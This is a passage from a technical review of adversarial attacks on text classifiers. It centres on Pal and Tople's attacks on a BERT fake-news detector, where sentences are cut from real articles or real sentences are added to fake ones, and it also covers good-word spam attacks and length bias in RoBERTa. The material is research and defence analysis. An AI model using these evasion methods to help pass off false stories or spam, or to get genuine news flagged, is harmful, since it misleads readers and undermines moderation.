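An attacker can get around a limit on queries per text by learning about the classifier beforehand, as Pal and Tople do with their shadow model. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) develops this idea with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its program, XARELLO, practises on one classifier and receives a reward whenever a swap moves the classifier's output closer to a misclassification. It then applies what it has learned to new texts, and needs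 fewer queries for each than methods that start afresh. Of the three classifiers attacked, the most vulnerable was also the largest, built on Google's two-billion-parameter language model Gemma. However, the practice can take as many as 1.6 million queries (3,200 texts, 20 passes and up to 25 attempted swaps per text in each pass), compared with the 1,000 single words that Pal and Tople's attacker submits.

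## What pretrained representations record about the length of a text

Swapping words barely changes a text's length, but a writer can change it by adding or deleting whole sentences, which requires no list of synonyms. The change in length can affect a classifier's output only if the vectors it receives vary with length. The first step is therefore to check whether a teacher model's representations record length, before training a student on them.

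### How token vectors become one text vector

Pooling combines BERT's vectors for tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector for the whole text. Mean pooling takes the plain average of the token vectors. The other common method uses the vector of a marker token that BERT places at the start of every text. This vector contains information from the whole text because of attention, which updates each token's vector using a weighted average of information from all the tokens.

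To compare two text vectors u and v, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the norm of u, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Suppose every word has a vector of two numbers, the first of which is always 1, and a text is represented by the average of its word vectors. If one text consists of the single word (1, 2) and another of the single word (1, −2), their cosine similarity is (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6. Adding the word (1, −1) to the first text and (1, 1) to the second changes the averages to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the similarity rises to 0.75/1.25, or +0.6. It rises because averaging cancels much of the difference between the words and keeps the first number, which they share.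 If each text had repeated its own word instead, the averages and their similarity would have stayed the same.

The same thing happens with more words. If the shared part has squared norm m², and the words differ from it independently, with an average squared distance of s², two texts of n random words have a similarity of roughly m²/(m² + s²/n). With m² = 1 and s² = 10, the similarity is 0.50 at 10 words and 0.94 at 150.

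### Early tests on single sentences

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether sentence vectors record length by using a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict one property of a text from its vector alone. The probe had to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length bands, and always guessing the most common band would have been right for 20% of the test sentences. The probe chose the right band for 45% to 65% of sentences when given plain averages of word vectors, depending on the size of the vectors, and for 82% to 87% when given large enough vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input.

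The result for averages surprised Adi and colleagues, because an average doesn't record how many words went into it. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the probe was not relying mainly on words typical of long sentences. Adi and colleagues explain the result by the norm of the average, which shrinks as more words cancel one another out. In the example above, it falls from 2.24 to 1.12 when the second word is added. Cosine similarity does not depend on the norm, but a linear classifier's score, w·f(x) + b, depends on both the norm and the direction of f(x).

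In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a sentence's length from the vectors produced by encoders, the networks that turn text into vectors. The probes worked even on encoders with random weights, which were given pretrained word vectors as input. With six length bands, probes on three such encoders scored 37%, 73% and 90%, against 20% for always choosing the most common band. Some of the length signal is therefore a by-product of how an encoder combines its input. Training for another purpose can weaken the signal. As one encoder learned to translate, the probe's accuracy on length fell to about 80%. Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, those that preserved length better tended to do worse on most practical tasks.

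### Repeating a text a hundred times

Long sentences usually contain more content than short ones, so these probes could not fully separate length from content. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) lengthened a text without changing its meaning by joining 100 copies of it. Tf-idf, an older method based on how often each word occurs, gives the original and the repeated text identical representations.

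The researchers fine-tuned MiniLM, a small relative of BERT, on pairs of duplicate questions from the website Quora. Their training was contrastive, meaning that it pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. The questions averaged only 13.9 tokens. They then compared pairs of questions before and after repeating both:

| Pair | Original | Repeated 100 times |
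|---|---|---|
| "What is NLP?" and "What is computer vision?" | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| "What is natural language processing?" and "What is computational linguistics?" | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Repetition made two questions about different fields look almost as similar as two near-synonymous questions had looked without repetition. Similarities also generally rose across sentence pairs in STS-b, a standard benchmark. With the original MiniLM, before contrastive training, repetition had the opposite effect on the same sentences. A student built on either version would receive vectors that change with length. The direction of the change matters little, since training can weight the change positively or negatively.

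Xiao and colleagues trace the effect to attention. Let l(j) be the strength with which some token attends to token j, and let L be the sum of these strengths over the whole text. Token j then receives a share l(j)/L of the attention. Copying the text m times multiplies every word's strength by m, but the marker at the front still occurs only once, so the combined share of all the copies of j becomes

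l(j) / (L − l(marker) × (m − 1)/m)

In a text with a marker of strength 2, a topical word of strength 3 and a minor word of strength 1, their shares are 33%, 50% and 17%. With 100 copies of each word but still only one marker, the shares become 0.5%, 75% and 25%. The topical word gains 25 percentage points and the minor word only 8. Xiao and colleagues conclude that all the tokens move closer to the topical words, and that this effect builds up from layer to layer. After repetition, a text's tokens became more similar to its pooled vector in the contrastively trained model but less similar in the original model.

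The derivation explains less than it seems to. Both words' shares grow by the same factor, about 1.5, so the topical word is still exactly three times as strong as the minor one. This growth comes only from the attention the marker lost, and if the marker had received little to begin with, almost nothing would have changed. The derivation also assumes that a token's position hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues checked this by shuffling the words of one sentence in each pair and comparing the similarities before and after. On their measure of divergence, where zero means no change, contrastively trained MiniLM scored 0.258 and the original model 0.766. The assumption therefore holds much less well for the original model, and the derivation does not explain why repetition should have the reverse effect there.

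One proposed remedy for the length signal is to train encoders to treat a text and the same text repeated as a matching pair. A six-layer MiniLM trained this way on Wikipedia sentences improved its average ranking score on 14 search benchmarks from 0.126 to 0.182, on a scale from 0 to 1. With web search data, the gain was much smaller, from 0.118 to 0.127. These scores measure the quality of search results, so they don't show how much of the length signal the training removed.

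### Cutting comments short

Few writers would publish an article that repeats itself a hundred times, but many would shorten an article. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) measured the effect of shortening text on 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words. They kept the first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words of each comment and computed the average cosine similarity between comments at each length.

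With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare texts, the average similarity between two random comments rose steadily from 0.904 when they were cut to 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words. With BGE, an encoder trained contrastively to compare texts, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, which was also trained to compare texts, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend. Uncut comments followed the same pattern under DeBERTa, with an average similarity of 0.879 between two random comments shorter than 15 words and 0.970 between two longer than 120.

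An increase of 0.064 is eight times the size of an effect that Liu reported in an earlier study of the same forums. That study used DeBERTa similarities and concluded that conservative users' comments had become more alike, relative to their earlier trend, after December 2022. But those users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. To see how much length alone could explain, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month. The scrambled data reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservative and liberal users.

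Representations of longer comments tend to lie closer to the average direction of all comments, as expected from the averaging example. The correlation between this closeness and the logarithm of comment length is 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in log length, but a classifier can also use the other directions to infer length.

Liu and Shu also found a length signal in mpnet's vectors, despite the model's flat average similarity. When they split that average into contributions from separate directions, the signal appeared among directions that contribute little to the total. Subtracting the average vector, a common correction, did not remove the signal from DeBERTa. After this correction, similarity fell from 0.337 at 10 words to 0.026 at 40, then rose to 0.321 at 150.

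The pattern also depends on the texts. On answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, DeBERTa similarities again rose with length, but BGE similarities were nearly flat and mpnet similarities fell as length increased to about 40 words. So a developer can't predict from one collection of texts how length will appear in the vectors of another.

Liu and Shu's test shows that cutting a text changes its vector, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of words from the effect of the amount and variety of content. They describe the content as fixed because the comments, authors and topics are the same at every length. However, the first 10 words of a comment contain less information than the first 150, which often cover several points.

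### Length or mixed content

In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that variety within a text matters more than its length. They split two collections, scientific abstracts and the novel *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, into sentences. They then extended each sentence into a text of two, five or ten sentences by repeating it, adding the sentences that came next, or adding random sentences from the same collection. For each version, they measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the resulting vectors.

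Lengthening texts by repetition brought their vectors together slowly, adding the next sentences did so faster, and adding random sentences was fastest. On the abstracts, with a larger version of BGE, going from one sentence to ten reduced the average distance between vectors about three times as much with random sentences as with repetition. Two other encoders gave the same order.

Their explanation is averaging. Suppose a text's vector points in the direction of the average of its k sentence vectors, all of norm 1, and those sentences lie at an average distance D from one another. The average distance between the text and its own sentences is then

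1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

The formula gives 0.26 for ten sentences with D = 0.5, and zero for ten copies of one sentence, since D is then zero. Real encoders process all the sentences together, so the formula may not hold exactly for them. But when Gao and colleagues tested five encoders on five collections, texts with more varied sentences lay further from those sentences, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99.

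The formula predicts no effect from repetition, yet repetition still produced about a third of the concentration that random sentences did. Some of the change must therefore come from the number of tokens, regardless of their content. The paper's measure of variety, which it calls semantic shift, also depends on length, because one of its two factors is a sum of the distances between neighbouring sentences. That sum grows with every sentence that differs from the one before. The paper's case is strong when it compares different kinds of text at the same length, which avoids this problem. But all its encoders were built for search or for comparing texts, so its results do not show whether the same is true of plain BERT or DeBERTa.

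Repetition also left each text's nearest neighbours mostly unchanged. When Gao and colleagues searched the lengthened abstracts for an original sentence, the best match was almost always the same sentence repeated. The larger BGE model found the right text only about 42% of the time when each text was ten consecutive sentences, and about 57% when the added sentences were random. The consecutive texts were probably harder to tell apart because neighbouring ones shared nine of their ten sentences.

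The dispute makes little practical difference to a writer, because padding an article normally adds new content as well as words, and the vector changes either way. It matters more to a researcher who wants to identify which feature changed the label. If an added paragraph changes the label from "fake" to "real", the classifier may have responded to the greater length, to something in the paragraph, or to the weaker influence of the rest of the article.

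### From presence to use

A student model can still ignore length if its weights are at right angles to the change that length makes in the vector. Probes cannot show whether it does. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a probe recovered a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the model's task required it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) deleted features from a model's internal representations to compare what a probe reads with what drives the model's behaviour. Deleting features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output much more often than deleting the same number that only the probe used. Deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

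Changing a representation can confirm that a model uses the information the representation contains. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shifted a language model's internal vectors along a direction that predicts the remaining length, which made the model's answers longer. An outsider cannot alter the vectors inside someone else's classifier, so they have to change the length of the article itself.

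## Cutting and adding sentences to fool a BERT fake-news detector

Pal and Tople changed the length of news articles to attack a fake-news detector built on BERT. In one experiment, they deleted sentences from real articles until the detector classified most of them as fake. In another, they added sentences from a real article to fake ones, and the detector then classified some of these as real. An attacker needs only a rough idea of what the detector associates with each class to make either edit.

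### The detector and its training articles

The student model was the base version of BERT plus one simple layer that turned BERT's output into a verdict. Its accuracy was 92.1%, slightly below that of the GloVe students on the same task.

Pal and Tople fine-tuned BERT along with the new layer, but at a much lower learning rate. The rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.001 for the new layer and 0.000001 for BERT. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, recommends fine-tuning at 0.00002 to 0.00005, or 20 to 50 times the rate they used for BERT. The student's representations therefore probably stayed close to the public model's, although Pal and Tople did not measure the difference. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) found that even ordinary fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers, and *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning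 Changes BERT* (2021) found that these layers also remain close to their original state.

The training articles came from a dataset that George McIntire compiled. McIntire (2017) explains in *Machine Learning Finds “Fake News” with 88% Accuracy* that the fake half came from a public collection of articles from the 2016 US election campaign, which the browser extension BS Detector had picked out. He collected the real half himself from outlets such as the New York Times, Bloomberg and the Guardian. Nobody checked the articles one by one, and he found a few from reputable publishers among the fakes. Any habitual difference between the two groups of publishers can therefore help to predict the label. McIntire trained a simple classifier that counted two-word phrases, with 91.7% accuracy, almost the same as the BERT student's. The two figures are only roughly comparable because he used a larger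 version of the dataset, with 10,558 articles instead of 6,335.

One of these differences was length. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the rest of a longer article never reaches the student. In the training data, 72% of real articles reached this limit, compared with 45% of fake ones.

Suppose a program used nothing else and called an article real if it filled the window and fake if it didn't. It would be right about 72% of the real articles and 55% of the fake ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be

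(72% + 55%) / 2 = 63.5%

This is better than the 50% expected from guessing but far below the student's 92.1%. An article that fills the window is 1.6 times as likely to be real as fake (72 to 45), and a shorter one is about twice as likely to be fake as real (55 to 28).

### Cutting real articles

Pal and Tople progressively removed sentences from 100 real and 100 fake articles. At full length, the student model classified about 90% of each group correctly. As the articles got shorter, its accuracy fell to 12% on the real ones and rose to 100% on the fake ones. By then it labeled 188 of the 200 articles fake, and its overall accuracy was 56%, little better than guessing.

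The paper's summary gives 78% as the share of real news misclassified under the attack, but 78 is the fall in accuracy in percentage points, from 90% to 12%. The attack accuracy, meaning the share of shortened real articles that the student labelled fake, was 88%. The student had misclassified about ten of the 100 articles before they were shortened.

Such a large effect from a two-to-one cue is surprising. Suppose the classifier gives a real article that fills the window odds of 10 to 1 of being real. If a cut changed only whether the article filled the window, and the classifier gave this exactly the weight that the training data justify, the cue would go from favouring "real" by 1.6 to 1 to favouring "fake" by about 2 to 1. That would divide the odds by 3.1, leaving the article about three times as likely to be real as fake, so its label would not change.

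One possible explanation is that the cue is much stronger for very short articles. The figure of 63.5% comes from a rule that treats an article of 500 tokens like one of 30. If 10% of the fake articles but only 1% of the real ones had fewer than 50 tokens, an article that short would be ten times as likely to be fake as real. Such articles would make up only 5.5% of the data, so they would hardly affect the rule's accuracy. Pal and Tople plotted the lengths of the training articles, but the percentages they quote concern only the 512-token limit. The classifier can also extrapolate. Even if the training data contained no two-sentence articles, the classifier applies the same weights to one, and its score keeps changing as the vector moves further in the direction associated with shortness.

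The other explanation is that cutting an article removes evidence that would otherwise outweigh the effect of its length. Suppose 20 sentences fill the window and each sentence of a real article adds 0.2 to the score for "real". If scores are log odds, filling the window adds 0.47, which is ln(72/45), and not filling it subtracts 0.68, since ln(28/55) is −0.68.

| Sentences left | Score from sentences | Score from length | Total | Verdict |
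|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +4.0 | +0.47 | +4.47 | real |
| 10 | +2.0 | −0.68 | +1.32 | real |
| 5 | +1.0 | −0.68 | +0.32 | real |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.68 | −0.08 | fake |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.68 | −0.28 | fake |

The length score is the same in the last four rows, but it determines the classification only when few sentences are left to outweigh it. A fake article whose sentences each contribute −0.2 goes from −3.53 to −1.08 when cut from 20 sentences to two, so it is still classified as fake. This simple model therefore reproduces both of Pal and Tople's results with a cue no stronger than the one in their data. BERT does not add up sentence scores, but any classifier that weighs several kinds of evidence will depend more on the remaining kinds when the others are removed.

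### Whether length was the cause

If the detector gives too much weight to length, it has a flaw that better training might correct. If it has too little evidence left to classify the article, its behaviour is more reasonable. A person who saw only two sentences of an article could not judge it well either, and might fall back on what they knew about short articles in general.

*A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) offers some support for the second explanation. It found that a model's accuracy rose with the average length of the articles in a dataset, and suggests that longer articles give the model more information. However, it compared a few datasets that also differ in subject matter.

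Pal and Tople write that removing sentences should not affect an article's classification. This is mostly right about the true label, because a true report usually stays true when shortened. Cutting sentences therefore preserves the label more reliably than many word swaps do. But this does not show that length changed the detector's output, because every cut also removed content.

A length-matched control would have helped to separate the effect of missing content from that of length. For example, the researchers could have replaced the deleted sentences with neutral filler, or repeated the remaining sentences until the article was as long as before, much as Xiao and colleagues did with their questions. Missing content would be the likelier cause if the detector still labeled these articles fake, and length if it labeled them real again. Later tests on shopping reviews and Urdu news controlled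 length more closely.

The experiment also doesn't show that the weakness came from BERT, because a network trained from scratch on the same articles could learn to use length too. Pal and Tople did not run the length attack on such a network or on their GloVe students.

Whether cutting sentences pushes an article towards "fake" depends on the detector's training data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a dataset in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A model trained on it labelled nearly everything fake in another dataset, where articles of both classes averaged 160 to 170 words. An attacker therefore has to find out which label a particular detector favours for longer articles, but can do so by submitting a few articles at two different lengths.

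### Who gains from a false alarm

Cutting sentences helps only people who want to discredit genuine news, because it makes Pal and Tople's detector rate false stories as even more fake. These people can't edit an article on a newspaper's website, but they can post a shortened copy and point out that the detector labels it fake. If a social network blocks whatever the detector flags, the copy won't spread there.

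People who want to spread false news need the opposite error, in which a false story is classified as real, and they can cause it more easily because they write the text. How much harm each error does depends on what the platform does with the verdicts. McIntire describes a data scientist at Facebook who must choose between blocking most fake news along with some real news and letting through nearly all real news along with some fake. Cutting attacks do more damage under the first policy, because a false alarm can remove a true report. Under the second, the main concern is false stories that pass as real.

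### Adding real sentences to fake articles

Pal and Tople's second attack relied on the student's vectors being very similar to the public BERT's, which an attacker can compute. Moving a fake article's vector closer to a real article's should therefore make the student more likely to classify the fake article as real.

They began with one real and one fake article that the student had classified correctly with high confidence, whose BERT vectors we call v(r) and v(f). To check that these vectors were useful reference points, they took 100 other articles of each class and computed the dot product of each article's vector with both. The dot product is larger when two vectors point in similar directions, and also when either vector is longer. It was larger with v(r) for 76% of the real articles and with v(f) for 78% of the fake ones.

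This check amounts to a small classifier. An article with vector x is nearer to the real reference, in this sense, when

x·v(r) > x·v(f), or equivalently x·(v(r) − v(f)) > 0

The second form is the linear score described at the start, with weights w = v(r) − v(f) and a constant of zero. Its average accuracy was 77%, so two articles were enough to find a direction that separates the classes moderately well. This direction only roughly approximates the student's decision boundary, which classified 92.1% of articles correctly.

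Pal and Tople then chose 100 fake articles with a length below 200, so that the additions would fit in BERT's window. They added sentences from the real reference article to each fake one, one at a time. The student had classified all 100 correctly before the additions, but its accuracy fell to 61%, which makes the attack accuracy 39%. With only 100 articles, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The student's accuracy fell most steeply between 5 and 10 added sentences, where the average dot product with v(r) also rose most.

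The attack relies less on the public model than this description suggests. Pal and Tople used the vectors to explain why the attack should work and to track its progress, not to choose which sentences to add. They took those sentences from an article that the student was confident was real, and an attacker can find such an article by querying the student alone.

### What the added sentences changed

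The rising dot product is an incomplete explanation because the article's dot product with the fake reference can rise by the same amount. Suppose the representations have two numbers, with v(r) = (2, 1) and v(f) = (2, −1), and a fake article starts at x = (1, −0.5). Its dot products are 1.5 with the real reference and 2.5 with the fake one. If the added sentences move the article to (1.5, −0.5), these rise to 2.5 and 3.5. The gap is still 1, so a classifier with the weights v(r) − v(f) would give the article the same score as before.

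This could happen if adding text made an article's vector more like those of articles in general. Pal and Tople report the average dot product with the real article but not with the fake one, so their results don't show how much of the movement was specifically towards "real". The drop in accuracy shows that some articles crossed the decision boundary, but not why.

Length is an obvious candidate for an unintended feature. In this dataset, longer articles were more often real, and every added sentence made a fake article longer. The choice of articles probably increased the effect, because those with a length below 200 had plenty of room to grow within the 512-token window. However, an article that grew from 150 tokens to 450 still did not fill the window, so whether it looked more "real" depends on how common real and fake articles were at each length below the limit.

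The additions also diluted the false content. Adding 300 tokens of genuine reporting to a 150-token false story makes the combined text two-thirds genuine. All the added sentences came from a single article, so particular phrases in it may also have affected the classification.

Pal and Tople did not run a useful control, which would be to add the same number of tokens from the fake reference article instead of the real one. If accuracy on the padded articles fell just as far, length would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 100%, the source of the sentences would matter, and repeating the experiment with several real articles, which they also did not do, would show whether the first was unusual.

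Dilution also makes the right label less clear. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) points out that a news statement can be partly true and partly false, or technically true but misleading, although detectors usually have only two labels. A padded article is an extreme case. Readers can still come away believing the false story, which is a good reason to keep calling the article fake. But the training articles were labeled according to their publisher, which doesn't settle how to label a text that combines sentences from both kinds of publisher.

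Pal and Tople's example of a permissible edit is adding a sentence that conveys the same message in different words. Sentences from another article do not do this unless the two stories overlap. Pal and Tople limited the share of words that could change in their word swaps, but here the added text could be longer than the original article. A reader might notice that the article changes subject halfway through and still believe the part they had already read. Pal and Tople leave a better definition of a permissible edit to future work.

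### Good words in spam

Spammers used the same method long before BERT existed, adding harmless words to their messages to get them past filters. This is called a good word attack. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well it worked against two kinds of filter. They trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 newer ones.

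One was a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence:

score = log(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ log(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects how common spam is. Each term in the sum compares how often a word in the message occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. A word more common in legitimate mail therefore lowers the score, and enough such words can outweigh any words typical of spam. The other filter, called maximum entropy, also adds up word weights, but uses the weights that best separate the two classes.

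An attacker has to find out which words lower a message's spam score. Lowd and Meek first tried methods that didn't require access to the filter. Random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better.

They then let the attacker query the filter. Starting from one spam message and one legitimate message, the attacker changes a word at a time until they have two nearly identical messages, one just on each side of the decision boundary. They can then add each word in a dictionary to the message that barely counts as spam. If the verdict changes to "legitimate", the word is a good one. With more queries, the attacker can also find the strongest good words. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, using the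 most effective word list in each case:

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in English | 898 | 845 |
| Common in English, rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Strongest good words found by querying | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

On ordinary messages, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. But it was less resistant to this attack. It gave some words much larger weights, so an attacker who could query it needed only nine words.

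A list of unrelated words is easy to spot, but Lowd and Meek note that an attacker could search the internet for paragraphs that contain many of the chosen words. The result would look much like Pal and Tople's padded articles. The main difference is that an attacker can predict the effect on the older filters by adding up fixed word weights, but can't do this with BERT because it uses context.

Adding a single sentence to an email can still mislead a filter built on a relative of BERT. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested a DistilBERT filter on emails that included the mailboxes of employees at the energy company Enron. Adding a legitimate sentence to the spam messages reduced the filter's accuracy from 97.3% to 92.2%, while adding a spam sentence to the legitimate messages instead reduced it to 76.2%. Each attack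 changed only about half of the test messages, so accuracy on the altered messages fell roughly twice as far. The researchers chose the sentences using word scores from a separate LSTM filter, so the attack did not depend on querying DistilBERT.

As with the news detector, it was easier to make genuine text look bad than the reverse. Developers of a spam filter might prefer this imbalance if they care most about stopping spam, but it lets an attacker get someone else's legitimate mail blocked if they can insert a sentence into it.

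### Retraining and its costs

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. In their test, attackers added up to 100 words to each spam message, stopping as soon as it got through. This got between 63% and more than 99% of the previously blocked spam past the filters. The researchers then added altered messages to the training data and gave them extra weight. The retrained filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, whether or not the messages contained the added words.

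That test used the same word lists before and after retraining. Lowd and Meek say they assume, and hope, that a filter's owner can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining would be harder to use against padded news. Once spammers overuse a word, it stops being evidence of legitimate mail, but someone padding a false story can take sentences from any genuine article, and new articles are published every day. A detector that learned to treat ordinary reporting as a sign of fake news would also start to reject real news.

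*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) lets features count only as evidence of spam. Adding words then cannot lower the spam score, which rules out good word attacks. A similar fake-news detector would count signs of falsehood but not signs of respectability. It is not obvious how to build one on BERT, whose vectors change as a whole when someone adds a sentence. The restriction also doesn't protect against attackers who delete suspicious words.

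Pal and Tople argue that retraining BERT more heavily should disrupt the sentence attack, because the student's vectors would no longer match those of the public model. But when they raised BERT's learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001, the detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 70%, only 6.5 percentage points better than the simple rule based on whether an article fills the window. They conclude that the defence reduces accuracy too much.

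The experiment shows little about fine-tuning at normal rates. The rate of 0.001 is 20 to 50 times higher than *BERT* recommends, and the original rate was 20 to 50 times lower. A rate in the recommended range might have moved the student away from the public model without this loss, but Pal and Tople do not report trying one.

They also measured only the loss of accuracy and did not repeat the sentence attack on the retrained detector. The mismatch in vectors might not have stopped that attack, since an attacker can still find an article that the new detector classifies as real with high confidence and copy sentences from it. Heavier fine-tuning is even less likely to prevent the length attack. The real articles in the training data are still longer than the fake ones, so length still helps a student that retrains all of BERT's layers to tell them apart.

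## When one class is longer: Amazon and Yelp reviews and an Urdu news corpus

Cutting an article removes content as well as length, so Pal and Tople's experiment could not show whether the missing content or the shorter length had misled the detector. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, avoided this problem by leaving every text whole and controlling length through their choice of training texts. They became interested in length through insurance work, where they wanted to warn analysts early about very costly claims. The files on such claims differ in length from ordinary ones, and the classifiers kept using that difference.

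### Training on long complaints and short praise

The researchers worked mainly with two public collections of reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. The Amazon collection has 3.6 million training reviews, and the Yelp collection has about 500,000 reviews in total. For each collection, they found the length threshold that, on its own, best separates the two classes, which was 92 tokens for Amazon and 127 for Yelp. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on only the unfavourable reviews above the threshold and the favourable ones below it.

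They split the test reviews the same way. One part follows the training pattern, with long negative reviews and short positive ones, and the other reverses it. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa on the full collections.

| Training reviews | Whole test set | Same pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Amazon, selected by length | 53.4% | 100% | 0% |
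| Yelp, all | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| Yelp, selected by length | 56.0% | 100% | 0% |

RoBERTa classified at least 94% of the reverse-pattern reviews correctly after ordinary training, but it got every one of them wrong after training on the selected reviews. The high accuracy after ordinary training shows that the reviewers' opinions are clear from the text, so missing content cannot explain the errors.

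The scores on the whole test set follow from the other two columns. If a classifier is always right about one part of a test set and always wrong about the rest, its accuracy equals the first part's share of the set. So 53.4% of ordinary Amazon reviews follow the pattern, and RoBERTa did no better than a program that only counts tokens.

In a sense, training worked as it should, because length was the better predictor. Among the selected reviews, length predicted every label, whereas RoBERTa gets 2% to 5% of reviews wrong when it has to rely on their content.

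Two sentence-pair tasks gave similar results. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was again 100% on the training pattern and 0% on the reverse. On MNLI, a natural language inference dataset with three classes, accuracy fell from 100% on the training pattern to 13.3% on the reverse, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

### How much the lengths have to differ

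Few real datasets separate the classes so cleanly by length. Baillargeon and Lamontagne therefore varied how much the lengths overlapped. For a 50% overlap on Yelp, they kept positive reviews of up to 230 tokens and negative ones of at least 90, so both classes contained reviews of 90 to 230 tokens.

They don't give a formula for overlap, but their figures fit the usual one. Sort the texts into length bands, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of one class in each band and q₁, q₂ and so on the shares of the other:

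overlap = min(p₁, q₁) + min(p₂, q₂) + …

If the classes are equally common, a classifier that uses only length can reach an accuracy of at most 1 − overlap/2. In the unaltered Yelp reviews, the two classes' length distributions overlap by 88%, so the limit is 56%, the same as the score in the table above. For Amazon, the overlap is 92% and the limit is 54%.

| Overlap in training | Amazon, whole test | Amazon, same pattern | Amazon, reverse | Yelp, whole test | Yelp, same pattern | Yelp, reverse |
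|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 95% | 94% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% | 77% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% | 98% | 38% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 60% | 99% | 15% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 53% | 100% | 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

As the overlap shrinks, accuracy rises on reviews with the training pattern and falls sharply on the rest. A developer whose test data have the same bias as the training data would see test accuracy rise while the classifier got worse.

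The harm probably depends on more than the amount of overlap. At 50% overlap on Yelp, every training review under 90 tokens was favourable and every one over 230 was unfavourable, so at those lengths the classifier could predict the label from length alone. Many of the errors may be at those lengths, but the paper does not break them down by length. In most natural datasets, both classes occur at every length. Pal and Tople's news articles overlap by at most 73%, the sum of the 45% of fake articles that fill BERT's window and the 28% of real ones that don't. That is between the 80% and 50% rows, but the same overlap might do less harm in the news data because a short article could still belong to either class.

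All these figures come from single training runs, so a gap of a few points could be chance. This hardly matters for the difference between 100% and 0%.

### Other models and the part that learns length

Other models show the same effect. Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the Yelp experiment with a larger RoBERTa, with Electra, which is pretrained on a different task, and with BigBird, which accepts longer texts. All three scored 100% on the training pattern and between 56% and 58% on the whole test set. The paper lists their accuracies on the reverse pattern as 0.001% to 0.023%. These are probably fractions mislabeled as percentages, meaning 0.1% to 2.3%, because Electra would need about that many correct answers on the reverse pattern to reach its slightly higher score on the whole test set.

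They trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on reviews selected by length to find out which part learns the length cue. The embedding layer turns each token and its position into a vector. The encoder's twelve layers update these vectors through attention. The classification head turns the final vector into a predicted class.

| Part trained | Whole test set | Same pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
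| Embedding layer | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Encoder | 56% | 100% | 0% |
| Classification head | 77% | 98% | 51% |

They conclude that the encoder learns to use length, that the head does so to a lesser degree, and that the embedding layer does not. The last result surprised them, since that layer records positions. But it is weak evidence, because the model was close to guessing on all three sets when only the embedding layer was trained. It had learned neither length nor opinion, so the result can't show which features the layer would have used if it had learned the task.

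The row for the head is more useful because it describes a student with a frozen teacher. The head still learned to use length, which confirms that RoBERTa's public representations encode length in a usable form. But it also classified half of the reverse-pattern reviews correctly, so it was using some evidence of opinion too. Training the encoder removed that evidence's influence. As with Pal and Tople's word swaps, fine-tuning made the student more dependent on an unintended feature.

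### Repairing the training data

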